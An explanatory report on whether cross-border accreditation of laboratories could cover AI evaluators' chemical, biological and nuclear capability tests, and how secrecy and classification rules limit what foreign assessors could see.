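# Accrediting AI evaluators across borders when chemical, biological and nuclear tests are secret

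## How accreditation lets one country rely on another's testing

Accreditation is an independent body's formal finding that a laboratory is competent to carry out particular tests and impartial in reporting them. Most accreditation covers ordinary things, such as the strength of concrete or the accuracy of a weighing scale. If the accreditation bodies of two countries have satisfied each other that they judge laboratories properly, they can agree to recognise each other's accreditations. A buyer or regulator in one country can then accept a test report from the other without repeating the test.

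Governments and companies now test whether AI models could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. By May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models and had designed its newest agreements with developers to support testing in classified environments, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. People in other countries use the same models, so their governments have an interest in knowing whether such tests are sound. Whether an assessor from one state could ever examine another state's test of a model's weapons-related abilities depends on what assessors have to see and on when the ordinary accreditation system gives foreign assessors access.

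### The laboratory and its assessor

The chain of trust begins with whoever does the testing. For most products this is a laboratory, which works to the standard ISO/IEC 17025. For AI models it is an evaluator, an organisation that tests them for dangerous capabilities. ISO/IEC 17025 applies to every organisation that performs laboratory activities, whatever its size (ISO, 2017), so a small AI evaluator could in principle use it.

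The standard covers much more than measurement. NATA's *ISO/IEC 17025:2017 Gap analysis* (2018), a guide from Australia's accreditation body, goes through the requirements clause by clause. A laboratory must define the range of work for which it claims conformity, excluding work it routinely buys in from others. It must document the competence each job requires and keep records of how it selected, trained, supervised and authorised the people who do it. It must show that it can perform its methods properly, and validate those that need it by showing they are fit for purpose. Measurements must trace back through an unbroken series of calibrations to international units such as the kilogram, or to another appropriate reference where no such unit applies. If the customer wants a pass or fail result, the laboratory and the customer agree beforehand on the rule for deciding it from the measurement.

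The laboratory also owes its customer confidentiality. It makes legally enforceable commitments covering everything it obtains or creates during the work, tells the customer in advance what it intends to publish, and treats the rest as proprietary. If the law requires it to release something, it notifies the customer unless the law prohibits this notice.

An accreditation body checks all this by sending assessors. They read procedures and records, question staff, and watch the staff carry out a real test, which is called witnessing. Witnessing is the most direct way to find out whether a laboratory follows its written procedures. If the assessment goes well, the body accredits the laboratory for a specific list of tests, called the scope of accreditation.

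Anyone who relies on that grant is relying on the judgement of the accreditation body, which is governed by a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17011. *ISO/IEC 17011*, a page from the US accreditation body ANAB, summarises the standard's requirements for competence, consistent operation and impartiality. Extracts from the standard in omb.report's *Attachment B* require an applicant to state the scope it wants and any limits on its capability. They also require the accreditation body to publish, without being asked, information about the laboratories it has accredited and about suspensions and withdrawals.

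Accreditation bodies have their own duty of confidentiality under clause 8.1 of ISO/IEC 17011. It should be familiar to laboratories, because the ISO committee responsible for both this standard and the laboratories' own prescribes common confidentiality requirements. Publication can conflict with confidentiality even in routine work. Gravel (2024) warns in *Chapter 7* of a training course on ISO/IEC 17011 that publishing scopes and suspensions may put some North American accreditation bodies in breach of their agreements with laboratories.

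These duties all assume that the assessor sees the material and then keeps it confidential. This matters a great deal for CBRN testing, because a promise of confidentiality protects a company's trade secrets well enough but does not authorise anyone to receive information that a government has restricted.

### Who checks the accreditation body

An accreditation body could be lax or too friendly with the laboratories that pay its fees. Other accreditation bodies therefore examine it in a procedure called peer evaluation. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) wrote the common rules. The latest version (IAF/ILAC, 2025) becomes mandatory in March 2027, and the Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation has already aligned its regional procedures with the IAF/ILAC rules (APAC, 2026).

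The accreditation body under evaluation sends its documents about three months ahead. A team from other accreditation bodies then spends roughly a week on site. Preferably no more than two of its members come from any one economy, and none may have worked for the body or advised it in the previous three years. The team reads a sample of files for every standard in which the body seeks recognition. It also looks closely at how the body chose its assessors, including whether the person sent to a microbiology laboratory knew microbiology. A separate group reviews the team's report before the members of the arrangement decide. A body that passes repeats the evaluation every four years. One that does not fix serious problems can lose its recognition or have it suspended for up to six months.

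Besides reviewing files, members of the team go to laboratories to watch the accreditation body's assessors at work, and IAF/ILAC use the word "witnessing" for this too. The laboratory's staff run a test, the assessor watches the staff, and a visitor from another country watches the assessor. For APAC, the main purpose is to find out how competent the technical assessors are, and it is hard to tell whether an assessor has asked the right questions about a test without seeing the test.

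Foreigners regularly become involved at the peer evaluation stage, because the evaluation team is deliberately drawn from other countries. A laboratory's assessor often comes from the laboratory's own country, though accreditation bodies also accredit laboratories abroad and must have a policy for doing so.

The team usually witnesses at least one assessment for each accreditation standard. IAF/ILAC let a regional group skip some standards in a given round if the team covers at least half of them each time and all of them within two rounds, but APAC does not. Every kind of testing falls under a single standard, ISO/IEC 17025, so an accreditation body with several hundred testing laboratories might pass after the team has watched an assessment at one of them and read files on a sample of the others. The team chooses which assessment to watch from a list the body supplies, taking risk into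 account, and under APAC's procedures the laboratory has to agree to the visit.

In "extraordinary situations", such as war or a pandemic, IAF/ILAC rules let a group replace some or all witnessing with a review of more files. But the definition covers unforeseeable events, and a standing secrecy law is foreseeable, so using this clause for classified tests year after year would be hard to justify.

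At this level too, everyone with access to confidential information signs a declaration promising to protect it. Within 31 days of the decision, APAC's teams must dispose of the documents they obtained. The report is not made public, but the body may ask for permission to show it to particular interested parties.

### One arrangement in place of two

A body that passes peer evaluation can sign a recognition arrangement, under which the signatories treat one another's accreditations as equivalent to their own. ILAC and IAF ran the two worldwide arrangements until 1 January 2026, when Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) replaced both organisations.

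The two predecessors agreed in 2019 to merge, and the new body, a not-for-profit society, registered in New Zealand in December 2024. IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026) describes a single arrangement that covers everything the old two covered, with six regional organisations, including APAC, still supporting the peer evaluations. Very little changes for laboratories. Existing accreditations are still recognised, and the old marks remain valid until about January 2029. The handover was still under way in April 2026, when Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), a letter to regulators, reported that a majority of former members had transferred.

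A signatory's recognition covers specific activities. Global ACI's *Signature Sheet, Global-ACI Mutual Recognition Arrangement* (2026) for Lithuania lists seven entries for the national accreditation agency, each with a standard and a date. One is "Testing ISO/IEC 17025", with recognition dating from January 2018. The sheet does not break testing down by subject.

The signatories are accreditation bodies, which undertake to follow the terms "to the best of our ability". Their signatures do not commit governments. The U.S. Department of Commerce said of a forerunner of the APAC arrangement that regulators in the participating economies had no obligation under it and could decline to recognise it. A state that distrusted a foreign CBRN test could refuse the result even if every accreditation requirement had been met.

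### A test report crosses a border

Suppose a Lithuanian retailer orders ceramic mugs from a factory in Hong Kong. The purchase contract includes the clause recommended by Global ACI, which requires test results to come from a laboratory whose accreditation body has signed the Global ACI arrangement for the relevant standard and scope. The factory sends some mugs to a local laboratory accredited to measure how much lead escapes from a glaze. A technician fills them with dilute acid, leaves them for a day and measures the lead in the liquid. The laboratory issues a report with the method, the result and the accreditation mark.

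The retailer's compliance officer in Vilnius can check the rest from a desk. The Hong Kong Accreditation Service (HKAS) publishes the scopes of its laboratories, and this laboratory's scope covers lead release by the method on the report. HKAS's *Multilateral/Mutual Recognition Arrangements (MRA)* confirms that HKAS has signed the Global ACI arrangement and is recognised for testing. The officer accepts the report without anyone travelling from Lithuania or testing the mugs again. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Mutual Recognition Arrangement (MRA)* advertises this benefit to exporters.

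The officer has seen almost none of the evidence, because the laboratory's notebooks, the assessor's findings and the peer evaluation report on the Hong Kong service are all confidential. The system still works because the assessor has examined the laboratory, and the foreign team has examined a sample of the assessors' work. Recognition therefore does not require the final reader to see the confidential material. An AI evaluator could likewise withhold every question in a CBRN test from the governments that receive its report. The difficulty comes when assessors or peer evaluators are not allowed to see the material they are supposed to check.

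### Where AI evaluation stands

No such chain yet exists for evaluators of dangerous capabilities. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026), Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues find that there are no criteria or institutions for accrediting or certifying AI evaluators. They say this about credentials for individuals, but they reach much the same view of organisations, finding that the standards and institutions that would establish an evaluator's competence or the validity of its methods do not exist yet.

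Accreditation already covers some kinds of AI testing and inspection. In June 2026 ANAB (2026) announced that it had accredited an NVIDIA laboratory that inspects the safety of robots and other physical AI systems, under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies. The French accreditation body has accredited a biometrics laboratory to ISO/IEC 17025, with recognition across the EU (Biometric Update, *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU*). A US government programme has accredited another laboratory for bias testing of biometric systems (Biometric Update, *BixeLab accredited by NIST for biometric bias testing*). An assessor could check that laboratory's work because there was a published standard for that kind of test, ISO/IEC 19795-10.

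Tests of dangerous capabilities have nothing comparable. The nearest thing is a set of shared practices from the international network of government AI institutes. NAAIMES (2026), the network's best-practice document on automated evaluations, covers multiple-choice and open-ended tests of what models can do. It does not cover how evaluators should build their own evaluations, which an assessor would want to know about.

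Kalkar and colleagues describe a California law of September 2026 that lets a state agency designate independent verification organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods, though no developer has to use one. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits of catastrophic risk. An agency that designates evaluators does part of an accreditation body's job. But the laws, as Kalkar and colleagues describe them, involve no peer evaluation by foreign counterparts, and without that a designation has no standing under the Global ACI arrangement.

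Kalkar and colleagues also give a reason for caution about recognition itself. They argue that a finding about an AI system should not transfer automatically to another jurisdiction or group of users, because risk depends on how and where people use the system, and that a new version needs a new assessment. This concern applies most to judgements about deployment. A measurement of whether a particular version of a model can answer questions in weapons-related chemistry should transfer more easily, much as the lead result does, so long as nobody takes it to cover later versions or to show that the model is safe to release.

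On paper, an accreditation body already recognised for testing could apparently accredit an AI evaluator without a new international agreement, because recognition is tied to the ISO/IEC 17025 standard rather than to a field of science. The body would need assessors who understand both the AI models and the weapons science. Without an agreed method, they would have to judge the evaluator's test on its merits by examining the questions, the grading and the expert knowledge behind both.

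## What is secret in chemical, biological and nuclear tests of AI models

To judge a CBRN test on its merits, an assessor would want to see most of what went into it. Evaluators already publish some of this material and withhold the rest for several reasons. A foreign assessor's chances of seeing what is withheld depend on the reason for withholding it.

Some material is commercially confidential, such as an unreleased model, and an evaluator can show it to a foreign assessor if the owner agrees. Other material could help somebody make a weapon if published, though no law marks it as secret. The evaluator can show this to someone it trusts to keep it safe. Sharing export-controlled information with a foreigner may require a licence, and only people authorised by a government can see classified information.

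### The parts of a test

The right-hand column of this table generalises from company reports and US government announcements. Individual tests vary.

| Part | What it contains | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | The imagined attacker, their aim and their resources | Public in outline; details sometimes withheld as hazardous |
| Questions or tasks | What the model, or a person using it, has to do | Mostly private, as hazardous or to stop developers training on them; classified in some government tests |
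| Answer key | Correct answers and marking criteria | General scales public; specific answers hazardous, and possibly export-controlled or classified |
| Expert graders | The people who judge the answers | Qualifications public, names usually private; some may hold classified knowledge |
| Model with safeguards removed | A version that seldom refuses dangerous requests | Commercially confidential and hazardous |
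| Model outputs | Everything the model writes during the test | Mostly private as hazardous; export-controlled or classified if the content is |
| Danger threshold | The score that causes concern | Public in many company tests; sometimes classified in government ones |
| Result | Scores and the conclusion drawn from them | Public in summary from companies; often unpublished by governments |

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report that accompanied the model, shows how much a developer may disclose. It describes two threat scenarios. In one, people with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. In the other, a well-resourced team uses the model in place of rare specialists to develop a new one. The card includes the scale experts used to rate the model's help, from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts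 could offer). It also gives thresholds and scores. On two long virology tasks, for example, Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87.

The test tasks are published only in outline. A detailed question about acquiring a pathogen can reveal which steps experts find difficult. The answer key is usually more dangerous because it explains how to get past those steps, and export law may cover it if the technical detail is specific enough. A general marking scale carries much less risk because it describes how good an answer has to be without supplying one.

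More than one company can use the same private questions. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, while human experts averaged 0.221. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio built the test with the Center for AI Safety. Meta ran the same test on one of its own models, and its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists it among private tests of dual-use capabilities, meaning those with both peaceful and harmful applications.

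Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that refuses may do badly on a test it could otherwise have passed. Evaluators therefore often test a version without these safeguards. Anthropic ran its expert sessions and some automated tests mainly on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that lacked them. Such a version also needs protecting. In the card for an earlier model, Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that without safeguards that model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

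Outputs make witnessing particularly difficult because nobody knows in advance exactly what the model will write. An assessor watching a live session might see something the evaluator had not planned to show.

The choice of graders can affect a result as much as the choice of questions. Two chemistry experts likened the help they got from Mythos 5.1 to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third scored it 0. An outside critique, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably cannot replace the specialists needed for a new weapon. But it objects that only three experts covered chemistry, and that Anthropic disclosed no outside check of its unpublished chemical and biological evidence. Because the scores differ so much, an assessor would want to read the records of the three sessions and find out what each expert knew. That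 would mean handling hazardous information, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it would require a security clearance.

### A large test outside government

Amazon and Nemesys Insights, a firm that assesses the national security risks of AI, ran one of the largest published CBRN tests, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). They tested whether an unreleased model helped non-experts plan an attack better than an ordinary search engine did. Evaluators call this improvement "uplift".

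The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and got 527 usable participants. Most had taken at least one college course in a relevant science but had not finished a degree in it. The nuclear scenario required no minimum coursework. Each participant spent six hours writing a plan. One group used only a search engine, another had the model from the start, and a third used only a search engine on the first day, then came back for four hours to revise their plans with the model. This let the researchers measure separately whether the model helped people create a plan and whether it helped them improve one.

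Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. There were 46 technical and 32 operational experts, but only 67 people in all, because the radiological and nuclear panels largely overlapped. Two technical and two operational experts scored each plan, and extra graders scored it too when the scores were far apart. Technical experts judged whether the science was accurate and complete and how likely each step was to work. Operational experts, whose backgrounds included terrorism research and military, intelligence or police careers, judged practical matters such as the chance of getting caught.

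Gupta and colleagues counted a model as providing "material uplift" only if, on at least one measure, it raised scores for both new and revised plans by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale.

Only the radiological domain met this criterion. In chemistry the model improved some operational aspects of revised plans but not the science, and in biology and the nuclear scenario there was no material uplift. Yet graders rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's 69% of the time in chemistry, 68% in the radiological domain, 26% in the nuclear one and 19% in biology. The threshold on that measure was 10%, so a test based only on the quality of instruction would have flagged all four domains. Amazon changed the model's training and its content filters, and in a retest the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

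The paper includes the study design, scales, thresholds, scenario summaries and extracts from the grading guide. It does not include the finished plans or the 6,829 conversations with the model, which participants knew only by an alias. For the nuclear scenario, graders' estimates of success had to reach a threshold of 17%, and their estimate was 8%. The threshold comes from a non-public database at the University of Maryland, which records 23 known thefts or transfers of high-threat nuclear material. The material was recovered in 19 of those cases.

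An assessor would probably ask for the individual scores, because the rule for material uplift requires an improvement in both new and revised plans, but the discussion of the radiological result concentrates on new ones. The assessor might also ask why graders scored particular plans as they did. Much of that reasoning is unrecorded, because the grading guide barred experts from saying which steps were wrong or missing. This was a sensible safety precaution, since corrected attack plans would be more dangerous than the originals.

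Nothing in the paper suggests that the study used classified information. But graders could qualify through weapons expertise or an intelligence career, and a grader who learned the subject in classified work may be free to say that a plan would fail but not why. The study is also limited because nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have happened.

### How the domains differ

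The nuclear scenario in that study was about stealing and smuggling material, not designing a weapon. Amazon's earlier tests had the same limit. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (Amazon, 2025) reports that Nemesys tested earlier models with eight experts, who worked on the illicit acquisition, transport and use of radioactive or nuclear material. A private firm can apparently test this much with unclassified sources.

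Nuclear weapon design is different because states hold most of the detailed knowledge. The original science is about 80 years old, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear*, but much of the information about the most advanced American weapons is Top Secret. US law treats nuclear weapon information as classified from the moment it exists. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* says this sensitivity makes the risk hard for a private company to evaluate alone, and Anthropic has relied on the US nuclear agency for such tests. If a government writes the questions from classified knowledge, a foreign assessor may not be able to see the questions, the answer key or the graders' reasoning.

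In biology, by contrast, private organisations do much of the testing. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop Anthropic's virology tasks, and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied tests of biological design. Deloitte also tested Amazon's earlier models with 30 biology questions. Gupta and colleagues compare their study with ten earlier ones involving human participants, nine of which dealt wholly or mainly with biology. The relevant knowledge is useful in medicine and much of it is published in scientific journals, so the danger lies in selecting it, combining it and filling the gaps. An evaluator has good reason to keep the result secret, but is usually free to decide who may see it.

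Chemical testing looks closer to biological testing than to nuclear testing. Amazon gave its chemical testing to a group at Carnegie Mellon University. One part of the test asked models about the hazard ratings of 362 common chemicals. Those ratings come from a standard warning label, so the answers to that part were public. Another part used 39 hazardous substances, including chemical warfare agents. For the 2026 study, Gupta and colleagues chose a panel of 12 chemical experts by the same criteria as the biology panel, and most qualified through doctoral training.

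Chemical testing seems less developed than biological testing. Meta's overview of its tests lists several private biology tests but includes chemistry only as part of a public benchmark. Anthropic's automated tests for Mythos 5.1 were all biological, which left the chemical finding to the three experts who disagreed. A chemistry evaluation may therefore give an assessor fewer fixed questions with fixed answers and depend more on the people grading it.

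Chemistry and biology also involve some state secrets. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A test based on what intelligence agencies know about those programmes could be as secret as a nuclear one. Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Tests for them also seem to be more open than nuclear tests, since Amazon could test for them, find a problem and publish the finding.

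### Testing inside government

The US government has been developing ways to use its classified knowledge in tests of commercial models. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow for classified testing. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agreements renegotiate earlier partnerships and allow CAISI to test models before and after public release. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and staff from other agencies may take part in the tests.

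CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of models that were still unreleased. NIST does not say how many were about weapons or how many took place in classified settings.

The other agencies give feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members from November 2024: the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. The taskforce's subjects include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear security, cybersecurity, and conventional military capabilities. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* notes that the national laboratories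 are best known for developing the atomic bomb and are still central to the US nuclear deterrent. Through TRAINS, people with knowledge that private evaluators lack can examine commercial models.

Knowing that a test was run in a classified setting is not enough to tell which parts of it are classified. The questions might be secret, or they might be harmless while the evaluators worry about the model's answers. The government could also use a secure facility mainly to protect a developer's unreleased model. A foreign assessor would face a very different problem in each case, and the public descriptions of CAISI's work do not distinguish between these cases.

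Little of this testing has to become public. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

The clearest example of a classified benchmark comes from cybersecurity. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not mention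 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities, so it is not evidence that the United States has classified its benchmarks for those.

Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, that both the benchmarks and the thresholds under the order are classified. The voluntary framework for developers is not classified, but the White House had not published it at the time. If a government ran CBRN tests the same way, a foreign assessor might not be allowed to know even the pass mark.

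### Harmless substitutes

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by testing a model on safe tasks that need similar skills to weapons development, such as making a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls these "benign proxy tasks" and gives two reasons researchers often use them. Researchers who study how AI helps with weapons development, or who publish their results, may inadvertently break national security laws or treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention. This risk is greatest in studies where people do practical work with and without a model's help. Relevant data is also often classified, particularly when it concerns the use of AI by states.

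A proxy task, a safe substitute for a dangerous one, could make accreditation much easier. An assessor from another country could watch the whole test, read the answers and question the graders, because the test would involve little or nothing hazardous. But somebody has to show that success at the safe task predicts success at the dangerous one. This generally takes knowledge of the dangerous task, and that knowledge may be hazardous or classified. If it is, the assessor could not see the evidence that the test measures the right thing.

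An ordinary review of a test's method includes checking whether the test measures what it is meant to measure. For example, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its report on third-party assessments that reviewers might ask whether a test of pathogen knowledge captures the ability to make a weapon or only a good grasp of microbiology. To answer that, reviewers need the test specifications, the marking criteria and people who understand the weapon.

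One of Anthropic's proxy tests may give misleading scores. The test asks models to design DNA fragments that would get past the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met all five marking criteria for one of the ten pathogens tested. But Anthropic intends to drop the test because it increasingly doubts that the scores are good evidence of whether the designs would work biologically. The automatic marking may reject some valid designs and pass others that would not produce a working virus. An assessor could not have discovered this problem from the scores alone.

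In a safer exercise from the same evaluation, five teams, each with a biologist and access to the model, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant disease specialists' plans from the general biologists' plans. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought the task impossible without the model. An evaluator could show most of this to a foreign assessor, but results from five teams protecting a crop are rather weak evidence about people trying to cause harm.

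Even proxies are not always public. Meta places its intentional proxies for harmful biological agents in the same private, high-risk category as tests that involve the agents themselves. This caution is reasonable, because the choice of proxy could point a knowledgeable reader to the harmful agent. Good proxies for nuclear weapon design are also harder to think of, because a task close enough to be informative might itself be classified.

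### Which secrecy is necessary

Some test material must be kept from the public whatever the evaluator prefers, because detailed answers, useful outputs and models without safeguards could help an attacker even after the test is over. This doesn't rule out showing it to an assessor. Anthropic already lets outside experts work with a model that has no safeguards, and a careful assessor need not be a greater risk than they are.

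Secrecy that protects the test from developers is easier to work around. If a developer trains a model on the questions, even by accident, the score may reflect the model's memory more than its ability. Bengio and colleagues describe this problem for cyber benchmarks, and it applies to any fixed set of questions. It is a good reason to hide the questions from the developer whose model is being tested, but not from an assessor who has agreed not to pass them on. Once the evaluator retires the questions, this reason no longer applies, and the harmless ones could be published.

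Developers and outside assessors can negotiate over commercial secrets. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need, and warns that they may be unable to repeat a test exactly if that would expose sensitive information or company intellectual property. These limits could make an assessment worse, but a developer can agree to lift them, and the confidentiality duties in ordinary accreditation are meant to protect this kind of material.

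Some secrecy looks more like habit than a security need. Companies have published threat scenarios, marking scales, thresholds, graders' qualifications and summary results without any apparent disaster, so an evaluator that withholds all of these should have to explain why. It may have a good reason, since announcing that a model is unusually helpful with one kind of weapon might draw attackers to it. But the evaluator can often reduce this risk by delaying publication. Gupta and colleagues, for example, published the radiological result after Amazon had changed the model and retested it. Withholding the framework under Executive Order 14409 is harder to justify on security grounds because the government has not classified it.

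An evaluator cannot exercise this kind of judgement over classified information. This problem seems to arise rarely, if at all, in companies' published tests for chemical and biological weapons. In a test of nuclear weapon design, it could affect the questions, the answers, the graders' explanations and anything accurate that the model happens to write.

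## Classified information and the agreements that admit foreign personnel

The government that owns classified test material decides whether an assessor may see it, and governments sometimes give foreigners access. The United States and Britain, for example, have exchanged nuclear weapon secrets under an agreement since 1958. But a foreigner given access comes for a purpose both governments have accepted, and usually cannot pass on what they learn. Both limits complicate accreditation, which is meant to let people elsewhere rely on the result.

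### What a person needs before seeing a secret

Executive Order 13526 (govinfo) sets the main American rules for classified information. Before a person sees such information, a government agency must find them eligible, which is usually called granting a clearance. The person must also sign an approved nondisclosure agreement and need to know the particular information. Under a separate order, clearance for government employees depends on a background investigation (vLex's *Access to Classified Information*).

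The need-to-know requirement is often the harder one for an outsider to meet. The executive branch must have found that the person needs specific information to perform or assist an authorised government function. A chemist with a high clearance therefore has no general right to read about bomb design. An assessor from a private accreditation body might also struggle to meet the requirement, unless a government agency wanted the accreditation and asked for the visit.

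Classified information also may not leave official premises without authorisation, and agencies must control how people use, store, copy and send it. Anyone running a classified AI test therefore has to bring the model to the information. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), specialists from the US National Nuclear Security Administration had been testing Claude 3 Sonnet since April of that year. Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had been used in a top secret environment. An assessor who wanted to witness such a test would have to go to the facility and would probably have to leave any notes there.

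A foreign assessor also needs the consent of the state that owns the information. The order lets an agency pass another agency's secrets to a foreign government if the law or the President's directions allow it, or if the originating agency consents. "Foreign government" includes international organisations of governments, but does not obviously include UKAS, the private company that accredits British laboratories, or Global ACI, whose members are accreditation bodies. If the test also used information supplied by a third country, that country would normally have to agree too.

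An accreditation body's promise of confidentiality satisfies none of these conditions. It most resembles the nondisclosure agreement, but the government has to approve that agreement, so an accreditation body's own form would not count. The assessor also makes the promise to the evaluator, which cannot waive secrecy on the government's behalf. The promise does not establish that anyone has investigated the assessor or that a government function requires the visit. Nor does it make the accreditation body's office a suitable place to keep the file, which peer evaluators from other countries may later ask to read. Each of them would need access in their own right.

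The order allows agencies to disclose classified information to people who are otherwise ineligible only in an emergency, to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. This exception does not cover a scheduled accreditation visit.

### Why nuclear weapon data starts out secret

Most American secrets are secret because an authorised official decided they should be, but nuclear weapon information is protected by statute. After the Second World War, Congress kept the strict controls of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information* recounts that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 called the protected information "Restricted Data".

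Restricted Data now covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because it falls into the category automatically, though the government can remove it. On this reading, a physicist who worked out a bomb design at home from published papers could create Restricted Data without ever having seen a secret.

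The Department of Energy's rules, in the eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, limit what counts as Restricted Data. New information that fits the definition is presumed classified until the director of the department's Office of Classification makes a decision. The director considers, among other things, whether experts already know the information and whether it would help a terrorist or another state, and cannot classify it if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. The rules presume that basic physics, the general effects of nuclear weapons and the ordinary properties of uranium and plutonium are unclassified, but that detailed designs of nuclear explosives are Restricted Data, even if the weapon has been retired. A test about weapon design would therefore almost inevitably involve Restricted Data.

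The same rules limit what graders can tell an assessor. Someone with access to Restricted Data must not confirm that suspected Restricted Data in the open literature is accurate, or add to it, because an informed comment can do more damage than the original text. Likewise, if a model wrote something close to a real design, a grader who told an uncleared assessor that the answer deserved full marks would reveal a secret, even if the questions were hidden.

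### Text written by an AI model

Lawyers disagree about how the "born secret" rule applies to text that a model writes. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that instructions for building a nuclear bomb may well be Restricted Data even if the model assembled them entirely from public sources. They rely on a 1979 case in which a judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The writer had worked from public material and interviews. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had previously disclosed together, and a capable model might do the same.

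Zhang and Henderson extend the argument to the models themselves. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and users can extract nuclear secrets from them, the weights might be Restricted Data too. If the developer keeps the weights private and can filter the model's outputs, perhaps only the outputs would be Restricted Data.

At least for private companies, the Department of Energy's own rules are difficult to reconcile with the idea that private text is secret the moment it appears. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data. They must do so in writing, and the department must then announce the decision publicly, though it need not give details. The department has rarely used this power. Secrecy News identified one case, the SILEX process for enriching uranium, and then learned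 from the department's classification director of at least one more, involving a similar laser technology. Because the procedure requires the personal attention of the Secretary or Deputy Secretary, it is poorly suited to classifying thousands of chatbot answers.

There is also a constitutional objection. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects text that people create with language models. They also argue that a government seeking to stop publication of AI research would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A working bomb design might meet this test, but most of what a model writes about nuclear physics would not. The *Progressive* case settles little, because the government dropped it after similar information appeared elsewhere, and no higher court ruled.

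The position is probably clearer for an assessor who wants to watch a government test. The rules define government information as information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it, which seems to cover a model's answers to government evaluators. The ordinary presumption of secrecy would then apply, and staff would have good reason to treat any doubtful answer as Restricted Data until a trained classifier had reviewed it. A private evaluator that put the same question to the same model would own an answer of uncertain status. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds and guidance for developers. Without them, a cautious private evaluator might refuse to show plausible weapon designs to any assessor, foreign or American.

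### Agreements to protect each other's secrets

Governments that regularly share secrets usually sign a general security agreement first. The United States has such agreements with many countries, including one signed with Japan in 2007 that covers classified military information. The terms vary, but they usually require the recipient to protect the information about as well as its owner would, to use it only for the purpose the owner supplied it for, and to get the owner's consent before passing it to a third state. These agreements do not oblige either government to share anything.

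These agreements often let each government vouch for its own people. If a Japanese official needs to attend a classified meeting in the United States, the Japanese government confirms the official's clearance, and the US government can accept this without repeating the investigation. This resembles a recognition arrangement, but a clearance establishes only that the person is trustworthy. The host still decides whether the visitor needs the information and whether to release it to the visitor's country.

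NATO has a similar system for 32 countries. A 1997 agreement requires members to vet their own nationals, to use NATO's classified information only for purposes connected with the North Atlantic Treaty, and to get the originator's consent before giving it to outsiders. A NATO clearance gives access to NATO's information but not to members' national secrets. A separate, stricter NATO agreement covers nuclear information.

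The European Union also needs the originator's consent to release its classified information to a country outside the Union. Its rules protect the interests of the EU and its member states generally, so they are less closely tied to defence than NATO's. If an EU body wrote a classified CBRN test for its own regulatory work, an accreditation visit might fit the EU rules better than NATO's, but the EU rules would not help anyone gain access to an American test.

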